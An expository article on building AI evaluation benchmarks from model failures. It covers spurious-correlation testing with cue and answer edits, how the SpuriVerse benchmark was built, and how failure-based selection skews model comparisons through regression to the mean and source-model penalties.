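# Building evaluation benchmarks from model failures, with counterfactual tests for spurious correlations

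## Spurious cues and the tests that reveal them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score an AI model. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right. Some more narrowly test whether a model goes wrong because of a misleading feature of the input, one that often accompanies an answer without making it correct.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, is asked about the weather in a photo of a person under an umbrella in bright sunshine. It answers that the weather is rainy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and builds a benchmark, SpuriVerse, from errors like it. The umbrella is a *cue*, a feature of an input that often goes with an answer but does not make it correct. The sunshine is a *core feature*, which does determine the correct answer. Umbrellas and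 rain appear together in photographs because people mostly open umbrellas when it rains. That association is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in much of the data but is not generally reliable, since people also carry umbrellas against the sun. The model's *reliance* on the umbrella is the extent to which its answer changes when only the umbrella is changed.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list several other names for the same problem, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. They complain that researchers who use one name seldom cite those who use another.

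### Association and reliance

A cue and an answer are associated when P(answer | cue) differs from P(answer). Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 photos, 200 show rain, 100 show an umbrella, and 80 show both. Then P(rain) is 0.2 and P(rain | umbrella) is 0.8. The association is strong, but it describes only the photos. A model could judge the weather correctly in every photo from the sky alone, and it would still answer "rain" for 80 of the 100 umbrella photos without using the umbrella.

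In real data too, Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) found a word pattern that went with a tenfold rise in the odds of one label, but neither of the two text classifiers they tested relied on it.

Drops in accuracy can mislead in a similar way. CounterAnimals, a benchmark for the image-and-text model CLIP, compares accuracy on photos of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. The paper introducing it attributes the lower accuracy on the unusual photos mainly to the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which introduces a method of masking regions of an image and recording how the model's output changes, instead attributes the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar categories. This is plausible, because photos of animals in unusual surroundings tend to differ from standard portraits in many ways besides the background.

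### Cue edits and answer edits

To isolate the cue, a tester has to change it and hold the rest fixed. A *cue edit* adds or removes the cue without changing the correct answer. If the tester removes the umbrella from a sunny photo, the correct answer is still "sunny", so the model's answer should not change. An *answer edit* changes a core feature so that the correct answer changes. If the tester keeps the person and the umbrella but turns the sunshine into rain, the model should now answer "rainy". Testers need both kinds of edit because a model that answered "sunny" to everything would pass every cue edit on sunny photos.

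In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) tried both cue edits and answer edits on a large collection of questions about photos, using a neural network to paint objects out. The cue edits removed an object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. The answer edits removed one of the objects to be counted in a counting question, so the correct number fell by one. Three models changed their answers after 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of the cue edits, and the one that changed its answers least often was not the most accurate on the original photos. After the answer edits, all three failed to lower their count by exactly one about four times in five. Some of the changed answers after cue edits may have been justified, because three people who checked roughly 5,000 of those edits all agreed that the original answer still held in only 91% of cases.

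The usual measure of a cue's effect is a difference between two accuracies:

effect = accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue

If a model correctly classifies nine of ten sunny photos that contain no umbrella (the cue-absent images) and five of ten that contain one (the cue-present images), the effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A cue counts as *confirmed* when its presence lowers accuracy by at least a stated amount. The test needs images in which the cue points to a wrong answer, because in rainy photos the umbrella would help the model, and the same reliance on it would give a negative effect.

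The measure is also a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the least steady of the three models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, 7.4% of the cue edits turned a right answer wrong, 6.9% turned a wrong answer right, and 3.5% swapped one wrong answer for another. Nearly 18% of the answers changed, yet accuracy moved by only about half a percentage point. Those edits removed many kinds of objects, whereas removing one well-chosen cue should push answers mostly in one direction. Even so, an effect near zero is weak evidence that a model does not rely on the cue.

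### Benchmarks with predefined groups

In the older approach, the builders of a test name the cue before they start. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. They treated CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in the same way, with hair colour as the answer and gender as the cue. The score that matters is accuracy on whichever group comes out worst:

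worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the equivalent in terms of error, which is the largest expected loss over all groups, where each group pairs one answer with one value of the cue. They explain that ordinary training goes wrong here because it minimises the average loss, which takes no account of groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a model can get them wrong with little effect on its average loss. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The networks had fitted at least 99.9% of the training images even in the worst group, so the failure appeared only on new photos.

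A gap of that size is good evidence that something is wrong, but it was not measured by editing the cue. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show blond men, so the gap combines the effect of having few examples with any reliance on gender.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why deliberately skewed training sets do not work for testing vision-language models. First, such a set shows whether a model picks up a correlation when trained on it, but these models have already been trained on enormous web collections, with whatever skews those contain. Second, the builder has to know the cue and the answer in advance and label both, which is practical for a few face attributes but impractical for every feature of a web-scale collection. Delzer and Bender had a similar problem even with small image datasets, where labelling groups by hand was often infeasible and the rarest groups had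 too few examples to tune a correction method reliably. Starting from a model's errors avoids the need to guess the cues, since each error may point to one that nobody had thought to list.

### Origins in tests of language

Many of these ideas come from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that their writing habits left clues to the correct label. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67% of the examples in SNLI, one of these datasets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "cat" were associated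 with contradiction. The association with "cat" probably arose because so many of the premises described photos of dogs.

These findings show only associations. The evidence that stronger models relied on these artifacts was less direct. Three leading systems scored 69% to 73% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had missed, and 92% to 93% on the others. Reliance on the artifacts would explain the gap, but the missed examples may just have been harder.

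In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "implies" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. They generated a test set, HANS, in which this rule often fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models with high scores on the ordinary test mostly got fewer than 10% right on cases where the rule fails, while guessing would get 50%.

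In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of existing film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised ones. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised ones. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) pointed out that workers who follow simple patterns change only some of the features that matter, so the edited data covers the task incompletely.

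Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wanted experts to do the editing. A contrast set is a cluster of small variations on one test item, usually with a different correct answer, and a model is consistent only if it gets the whole cluster right. Across ten datasets, performance dropped by as much as 25%. The team warned that passing a contrast set proves little, since nobody can write every nearby variant, though failing one is informative. They also kept models out of the editing, arguing that a test shaped by one model's mistakes takes on that model's quirks. Anyone who builds a benchmark from model failures goes against that advice and needs to address this objection.

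### The dispute over what counts as spurious

Kaushik and colleagues used a causal definition, in which a feature is spurious if intervening on it would not change the correct label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a much stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. They argued that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the answer, so with two possible labels, P(answer | feature) should be 0.5 for every word. They call such tasks competency problems. The word "amazing" appears more often in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it may be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone.

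Their account of how real datasets fall short is a small piece of mathematics. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an ideal, unbiased pool. Whenever a given word turns up with the label that the writer does not expect, the writer throws the example away with probability r and draws again. In the resulting dataset,

P(expected label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0, about 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't change the skew, but makes it easier to detect. A word that goes with one label 52% of the time is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences, which is noise, but 4 standard errors away after 10,000.

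On this view nearly every word in a large dataset ends up spurious, and Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, objected that the term then covers two different things. Compare the name "Spielberg" in a film review with the word "not". They separate the two with a pair of probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different, in an example that has both the feature and the label.
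- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither.

The director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because even a perfect reader has to use it, but never by itself.

This distinction determines which test makes sense. Editing the cue works for "Spielberg", but removing "not" tends to change the right answer, so a tester must keep the word and vary the sentence around it. The new material can then cause errors unrelated to the cue. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large got 56.2% right on HANS cases where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, compared with 93.6% on similar high-overlap cases from the ordinary test data. HANS uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such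 as certain passives, so unfamiliar grammar may account for a good part of the poor scores that made HANS well known.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reached a compatible view using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. If half of all favourable sentences and half of all unfavourable ones contain a negation, then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts anything on its own, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the task, not just word counts.

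This reply seems right for building tests, and researchers already rely on such judgements. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Others considered how a human would decide or the harm a model might do.

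Whether the umbrella is a spurious cue also depends on what else the photo shows. If the sun is visible, the umbrella is irrelevant to a question about the weather, and a cue edit is a sound test. If the photo is cropped so that no sky or shadow is left, the umbrella is the best evidence available. "Rainy" is then a reasonable guess, and a model that changes its answer when the umbrella is removed has not made an error.

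## How one benchmark was built, from 55,911 questions to 124 cues

SpuriVerse grew out of questions that other researchers had already written. Yang and colleagues put 55,911 of them to GPT-4o, a strong vision-language model from OpenAI at the time, and used its mistakes to decide which cues to investigate. In the final version of their paper, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, five steps lead from that pool to 124 questions, each with its own confirmed cue. Two of the steps only prepare images. The others remove items, as follows:

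| Stage | Items left | Share of the stage before | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers the questions | 55,911 | – | – |
| Its answer is wrong | 11,225 | 20.1% | Observation |
| GPT-4o attributes the error to a cue | 1,717 | 15.3% | Judgement by a model |
| People accept the attribution | 194 | 11.3% | Judgement by people |
| Accuracy is at least 30 points lower with the cue | 124 | 63.9% | Experiment |

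The 124 remaining cases make up 1.1% of the errors. This is a poor estimate of the share of GPT-4o's errors that came from misleading cues, because each step can discard genuine cases along with doubtful ones.

### Collecting the errors

We can follow the sunny umbrella photo through the steps. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample weather question that suits the photo, with four options: a sunny day, fog, heavy rain and a cloudy day. The correct answer is the sunny day. Suppose GPT-4o picks heavy rain.

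SEED-Bench, one of the four benchmarks that supplied the questions, has 19,242 four-option questions about images and videos, most of them written by software. For each image, several vision models first produced a text summary with captions, the objects and their attributes, and any visible writing. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then used the summary to write a question with one correct option and three wrong ones meant to resemble it. The SEED-Bench team removed questions that several language models could answer without the image. Human annotators answered the rest, and their choices became the answer key. The team also dropped images whose captions had five nouns or fewer. The remaining scenes are fairly busy, which suits a search for cues because they contain more things that could mislead a model.

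*SEED-Bench-2* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) extended SEED-Bench to 24,371 questions and added subjects such as charts, landmarks, emotions and visual mathematics. *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) contains about 25,000 questions written by crowd workers, most of which require common sense or general knowledge about the scene. The remaining source, NaturalBench, consists of natural photos with questions that vision-language models tend to get wrong. SEED-Bench, SEED-Bench-2 and A-OKVQA alone contain nearly 69,000 questions, so the pool of 55,911 must leave some out. It probably omits questions about videos, because Yang and colleagues' prompt has room for only one image.

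GPT-4o had to answer each question with only the letter of an option. It got 11,225 questions wrong, about one in five. For example, it chose heavy rain for a photo whose recorded answer is a sunny day. The letter alone doesn't show whether the umbrella misled the model, the model missed the sunlight for some unrelated reason, or the answer key is wrong.

### Attributing the errors to cues

In the second step, Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4o its errors again, with the wrong choice and the correct answer side by side. They told it that a spurious correlation was the most likely cause and asked for the two features that best explained the wrong choice. For the umbrella photo, it might have named the open umbrella and a dark patch on the pavement. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to cues.

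Two members of the research team then judged whether the cue in each of the 1,717 items plausibly explained the error. They could also reword cues that GPT-4o had described badly. For the umbrella photo, they might have deleted the patch on the pavement from the description and kept the umbrella. They accepted 194 items and rejected nearly nine in ten, a larger share than any other step removed.

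The two reviewers worked in a purpose-built program that displayed the photo, the question, GPT-4o's answer and the correct answer. They could load the cues GPT-4o had already proposed or ask it for new ones. In the same program, they could then edit a cue, have the images made, and see how models answered one image with the cue and one without it. The reviewers could therefore see some of the experiment's results before they had settled the wording of a cue.

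At this stage, the only evidence for the cue is that GPT-4o and two people judged it plausible that the umbrella caused the error. Nobody has yet tested this by changing the umbrella.

### Making images with and without the cue

For each of the 194 items, GPT-4o next wrote two descriptions of a scene, each one sentence long. It started from the question, the correct answer and the cue. One description had to make the correct answer true. The other had to keep the same context and add the cue. For the umbrella the pair might read:

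- *Without the cue:* A woman walks along a beach in bright sunshine.
- *With the cue:* A woman holding an open umbrella walks along a beach in bright sunshine.

The pair amounts to a cue edit, and the pipeline contains no answer edits.

Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, then made ten new images from each description, leaving the original photo unchanged. Each item therefore had ten cue-absent images (the paper's "core group") and ten cue-present images (its "spurious group"). People checked that the images matched their descriptions. In the umbrella example, every image needs visible sunshine, and only one set should show the umbrella. If the images fell short, the team could reword the description and generate new ones.

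The arithmetic for the cost is short:

194 items × 2 descriptions × 10 images = 3,880 images

At eight cents each, the images cost $310.40 in total, or $1.60 for each item tested and about $2.50 for each cue the experiment confirmed. This covers one round of images and excludes discarded attempts, calls to GPT-4o and the hours people spent reviewing, which probably cost more. Images are evidently a cheap part of the method, and doubling the number per item would have added only another $310.

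### Testing the effect of the cue

In the last step three models answered the original multiple-choice question for all twenty images of each item. They were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. Yang and colleagues kept an item if it met this condition:

max over the three models of (accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue) ≥ 0.30

The expression in brackets is the effect of the cue for one model. With ten images in each set, an effect of 0.30 means that the model got at least three more images right without the cue than with it. The umbrella item might have produced these results:

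| Model | Right without the umbrella | Right with the umbrella | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | −0.1 |

The item stays because the largest of the three effects, GPT-4o's, is 0.4, even though the umbrella hardly affected Gemini and Qwen did slightly better with it. If GPT-4o had got seven of the umbrella images right, its effect would have been 0.2 and the item would have been dropped. Since one model is enough, testing more models could only have increased the number of items kept. A confirmed cue in SpuriVerse is therefore one that lowered the accuracy of at least one of these three models. Each model was tested on only ten images with the cue and ten without, so some items may have passed by chance.

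This step is the experiment, and its result applies directly to the generated images. The claim that the umbrella also caused the mistake on the original photo is still an inference, but it now has much better support.

Of the 194 items, 124 passed the test and 70, or more than a third, failed, although GPT-4o and two people had all accepted the cues in those 70. Some of the failed attributions may still have been right. Yang and colleagues note that their generated scenes are simpler than the original photos, and a cue that misleads a model in a cluttered photo might not do so in a simpler scene.

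### Contents and categories

The finished benchmark has 1,364 questions. The 124 anchor items are the original photos that GPT-4o got wrong, and each comes with ten cue-present images, which add 1,240. All eleven images for a cue share the same question and options. The cue-absent images used in the test are not included. A new model's score on SpuriVerse is therefore its accuracy with the cue present, and it does not measure the cue's effect on that model.

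Many of the questions have fewer than four options. Yang and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 40.7%, when four-option questions alone would give 25%. If every anchor item has either two or four options, 78 with two and 46 with four would produce that figure:

(78 × 0.50 + 46 × 0.25) / 124 ≈ 0.407

To sort the cues, the team gave the full list to GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, asked it to devise a set of categories, and then checked each label by hand. The result was six categories:

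| Category | What misleads the model | Example | Number of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual predominance | The most conspicuous thing in the picture | Getting a person seated in the corner wrong because of a figure jumping in the middle | 46 (37.1%) |
| Object co-occurrence | Objects that usually appear together | Taking someone who is walking with ski poles to be skiing | 41 (33.1%) |
| Contextual cues | The background | Taking a person near a lake to be wet | Among the other 35 |
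| Physical properties | Texture or material | Taking a scarf for a stuffed toy | Among the other 35 |
| Visual resemblance | A similar appearance | Taking a mannequin for a real person | Among the other 35 |
| Spatial relationships | The position of people or objects | Taking someone to be kicking another person because their legs are close together | 2 (1.6%) |

Contextual cues, physical properties and visual resemblance together account for the 35 cues, or 28%, that the other categories leave over.

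The umbrella would count as object co-occurrence, a category that fits the idea of a spurious correlation well. Ski poles usually do indicate skiing, just as umbrellas usually indicate rain. Visual predominance, the largest category, fits less well. A jumping figure in the middle of a photo has no general association with the person in the corner. The model seems to have answered the question about the wrong person, which is more a failure of attention than a learned association. The mannequin presents a different problem, because its human shape is hard to remove without removing the mannequin. Yang and colleagues do aim for something broader than irrelevant features, describing their target as a dominant correlation that may be relevant but is not generally reliable. Even on that description, a good part of the benchmark probably measures whether a model attends closely to the right part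 of a picture.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Yang and colleagues say that taking all the errors from GPT-4o may have biased the benchmark, because the cues may be ones that are common in GPT-4o's training data. They expect the final test to partly offset this, since it adds two other models. But that test can only remove items, so it couldn't add a cue that regularly misleads Gemini but never misled GPT-4o. An item could also be kept based on GPT-4o's results alone.

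They also acknowledge that only two people, both contributors to the project, reviewed the attributions. The reviewers agreed with each other, but other annotators might have decided differently. Because so few items passed, small differences in strictness matter. If the reviewers had accepted 15% of GPT-4o's attributions instead of 11%, about 258 items would have gone on to the image test instead of 194.

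The benchmark is also restricted to multiple-choice questions, so the wrong option that goes with the cue is known from the start, and a computer can score the answers. But a cue's effect can only show up if the answer it suggests is one of the options. If the options for the umbrella photo had been sun, fog and snow, the question could not have revealed that a model took the umbrella as a sign of rain. Free-form answers could expose such cases, but a person or another model would have to grade them, which could introduce new biases.

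The authors warn that a good score on SpuriVerse does not prove that a model is free of spurious correlations. They have also released the scene descriptions behind the cue-present images, and they note that someone could use these to generate harmful training images that still raise a model's score.

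## Observed errors: how failures are collected and how selection skews comparisons

SpuriVerse began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong. This is an example of a *failure screen*, a rule that keeps only the items that one or more models get wrong. The model whose errors supply the items, here GPT-4o, is the *source model*. Researchers have applied failure screens to photos, sentence pairs and exam questions, usually because models had become too good at the existing tests. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues feared that such a test could reflect the quirks of its source model. How much it does depends on the rule for collecting the failures.

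### What each rule collects

SpuriVerse has about the simplest selection rule. It samples the mistakes GPT-4o makes on questions other researchers chose to ask, including slips it would not repeat. Some of these questions had already been selected for model errors, because they come from NaturalBench, which consists of pairs of natural photos that models confuse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that about 40% of NaturalBench's candidate pairs were discarded because one caption could describe both images. NaturalBench therefore covers confusions between photos that people can clearly tell apart.

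ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, long served as the standard test for image classifiers. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded new photos for 200 of those classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They chose classes so distinct that confusing them would be a glaring error, such as Persian cats and candles. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, then labelled ten crops of each photo. The team deleted the photo if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photos of each particular confusion, and finally picked out clear photos by hand. For dragonflies, these steps reduced 81,413 photos to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80.

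The 7,500 images in ImageNet-A are a sample of ResNet-50's firm errors on photos that people post online. Because the dataset limits how many images can show the same confusion, rare errors have more weight than they would in use, and the dataset can't be used to estimate which errors ResNet-50 makes most often.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was designed to exclude images that a model misclassifies only because the object is small or off-center. The team ran CLIP on 324 crops of each image (36 sizes at nine positions) and kept the image only if CLIP failed on every crop. The images came from seven existing collections, including ImageNet-A, a set of sketches and a set of artificially degraded photos. After people removed unusable images and doubtful labels, 10,980 images remained. These images sample CLIP's most persistent errors, and many came from collections that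 were already selected for difficulty.

Other builders ask people to write examples that make a model fail. For ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, crowd workers wrote examples while a model answered them, and they had an incentive to make it fail. The model was BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, in the first of three rounds and its successor RoBERTa-Large in the other two. For each new round, the builders retrained the model on data from the earlier rounds. AdVQA consists of questions about photos that people wrote to fool a model. Such tests sample the errors that writers can think of and provoke, so a cue that nobody has noticed will appear in them only by accident.

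AFLite needs no writers. It removes the easy items from an existing dataset in four steps:

1. A language model, trained on part of the task, turns each item into a list of numbers (its representation).
2. Many simple classifiers each train on a random part of the data and predict the answers to the rest from these numbers.
3. Each item gets a predictability score, which is the share of predictions for it that were correct.
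4. The algorithm deletes the items whose score reaches a threshold and starts again, until a round removes only a few.

AFLite keeps items whose answers a simple classifier can't predict from the model's representation. The full model may still get some of them right, so AFLite selects for errors only indirectly. It also keeps items of middling difficulty, which the rule for ImageNet-A discards.

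The strictest rule admits a question only if every model the builders tried fails it. Guo places two benchmarks from 2025 in this group, ZeroBench, which has questions about images, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. Each samples the errors that its tested models shared as of one date.

### Flukes among the failures

Many models don't give the same answer every time. If a builder keeps a question because a model failed it once, the failure may have been bad luck, in which case the model will probably answer correctly on the next try. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

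Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The model answers 900 of them correctly 95% of the time and the other 100 correctly 10% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 86.5%. In a single run we can expect

900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.90 = 45 + 90 = 135 errors

A third of these are flukes. If the model answers the same 135 questions again, we can expect

45 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.10 ≈ 52 correct answers

That is 38%, up from zero, although the model hasn't changed. A researcher who tried a new prompt on the second run could easily credit the prompt with the whole gain.

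A builder can get rid of most flukes by asking more than once and keeping only the questions that the model fails every time:

| Failures in a row | Questions left | Flukes among them | Accuracy on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 83 | 3% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | 0.2% | 10% |

In general, let p be the chance that the model answers a given item correctly, and let E stand for the average over all items. After k failures in a row,

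accuracy on the next try = E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k]

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. Ten crops of one photo have most of their content in common, so the ten crops in the ImageNet-A screen remove fewer flukes than ten unrelated tries would. Even so, a strict enough screen leaves hardly any. Guo had 66 classifiers label the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. On eight fresh random crops, these classifiers recovered the recorded label for only 0.7% of those images. (Many of the recorded labels were themselves wrong.)

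When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o again on SpuriVerse's 124 anchor items, it scored 17.26%, or about 21 correct answers, up from zero. This is some regression to the mean, though less than in the example. The later steps probably removed many flukes, because reviewers can't point to a cue that explains a random slip. We therefore can't use the 17.26% to estimate how many of the original 11,225 errors were flukes.

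### Scores below the guessing rate

Random guessing would score 40.7% on the anchor items, more than twice GPT-4o's score. We should expect this even though GPT-4o is a strong model, because the questions were selected for its wrong answers, and that selection did not depend on what a random guesser would answer.

If GPT-4o chose the wrong answer to a two-option question and would make the same choice nine times out of ten, it will score 10% on questions like this, while random guessing would score 50%. Any model with fairly steady answers will score below the guessing rate on a collection of its own errors, whether a cue misled it, the question was too hard or the answer key was wrong. A very low score for the source model is therefore not evidence of spurious cues.

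This explanation applies to other models only to the extent that they make the same mistakes as GPT-4o. The 14 other models Yang and colleagues tested also scored below 40.7% on the anchor items, so their mistakes must overlap considerably with GPT-4o's. A shared reliance on cues would produce this overlap, but so would ambiguous photos with one tempting wrong option, or errors in the answer key.

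### The penalty on the source model

Selection also puts the source model at a disadvantage against other models. Suppose models A and B each get 90 of 100 questions right and always give the same answer to the same question. They both miss the same five questions, and each misses five more that the other gets right. A benchmark made from A's ten errors gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 50%. A benchmark made from B's errors would reverse the scores.

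Scores that Taesiri and colleagues published show the same thing with real classifiers. AlexNet dates from 2012 and is much the weakest of these three on ordinary ImageNet photos:

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.75% | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% (source model) | 14.74% |
| CLIP | 75.03% | 71.28% | 1.86% (source model) |

On both harder tests, the source model scores below AlexNet. CLIP scores 71.28% on ResNet-50's errors but almost 0% on its own errors.

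Selection also lowers the scores of models closely related to the source model. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored only 2.17% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-Hard, a version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.02%, and all 68 models from OpenCLIP, an independent family of similar models, scored below 16%. The best classifier, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.00%, perhaps partly because it uses a much higher image resolution.

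GPT-4o's results on SpuriVerse fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues also drew 1,240 random questions from the four source benchmarks, in the same proportions as the anchor items. GPT-4o scored 82.18% on these, placing third of 15 models. It came last on the anchor items but third again on the cue-present images. If GPT-4o were unusually easy to mislead with these cues, it should have done badly on those images too, so its last place on the anchor items almost certainly results from how they were selected.

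### Changing the filter and keeping the data

These comparisons involve different images as well as different source models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, separated the two factors by keeping the data fixed and changing only the model that did the filtering. They used four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which test common sense with multiple-choice questions. They ran AFLite with each of 18 language models as the filter, from very small ones to DeBERTa, one of the strongest at the time. They then trained each model separately on the full tasks and scored it on every filtered set, averaging over several runs.

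Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest version of DeBERTa. Guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking changed from one filter to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense datasets, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may now be so close together that chance decides their order. A rough calculation suggests that chance matters a lot. If 1,000 items are left and two models each get about 40% right, the standard error of the difference between them is around two percentage points, assuming their errors are independent. When 18 models fall within a ten-point range,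 neighbours are on average only 0.6 points apart, so even a perfectly fair filter would change their order.

However, almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when tested on data that the same pretrained model had filtered. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Chance can't explain this pattern, because random noise would have moved some models up, and none rose.

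The evidence on tests that people write is more limited. Most models scored near chance on the second and third rounds of ANLI, but RoBERTa-Large, the source model for both rounds, scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues caution against a firm conclusion because only two of their 18 models had served as source models for such tests.

They also looked at how far the five people who labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI agreed on the answer. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. It was lower on the items that survived, and it fell further as the filters got stronger. Some of the surviving items may be difficult but fair, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. The usual scoring treats them all alike, so if three annotators chose one answer and two chose another, a model that gives the second answer gets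 no credit. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and having models predict how people's answers divide.

Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and none was a chat model like GPT-4o. Guo found a similar surplus of disputed items among the failures of six vision-language models on VQA v2, a large set of questions about photos with ten human answers each. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had disputed answers. The share was typically 44% among the questions that a single model failed, and 66% among those that all six failed. AdVQA is an encouraging exception, with only 10.5% of its answers disputed. Its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, which may explain the difference. Guo's test concerns the questions, though, and does not show whether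 the ranking of current models depends as heavily on the filter.

### The case for selecting failures

The usual argument for failure screens is that they leave room to measure improvement. Phang and colleagues point out that language models had already passed the human baseline on several standard tests, which left little to measure. A stronger reason is that some errors are too rare to study without selecting for them in some way. SpuriVerse's 124 cues came from 55,911 questions, so a random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about two of them.

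Hendrycks and colleagues argue that selection also directs attention to real weaknesses. ImageNet's test photos tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them can do well on them. Deleting the photos that a classifier gets right removes many of the cases in which a shortcut like this works. The team's main evidence is that other networks failed on the same photos, which makes the weaknesses less likely to be one model's quirks. DenseNet-121, which took no part in the filtering, scored around 2%, a drop of about 90 percentage points. A ResNet-50 first trained to recognise scenes, which might have been expected to make different mistakes, scored 1.56%. The students who built the collection scored about 90%.

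Later results narrow this claim. CLIP's 71.28% accuracy suggests that the weaknesses were largely specific to networks trained on ImageNet. Some of the failures also occurred because the object was small in a large frame, which is a real weakness but not a spurious correlation. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet-A photo and cropped it to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%.

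Averages over a whole test can also hide problems that a selected subset would reveal. Models that do better on ordinary data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, and researchers often take this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the unfamiliar data and found coherent groups of examples in which this pattern did not hold, some containing more than half of the test set.

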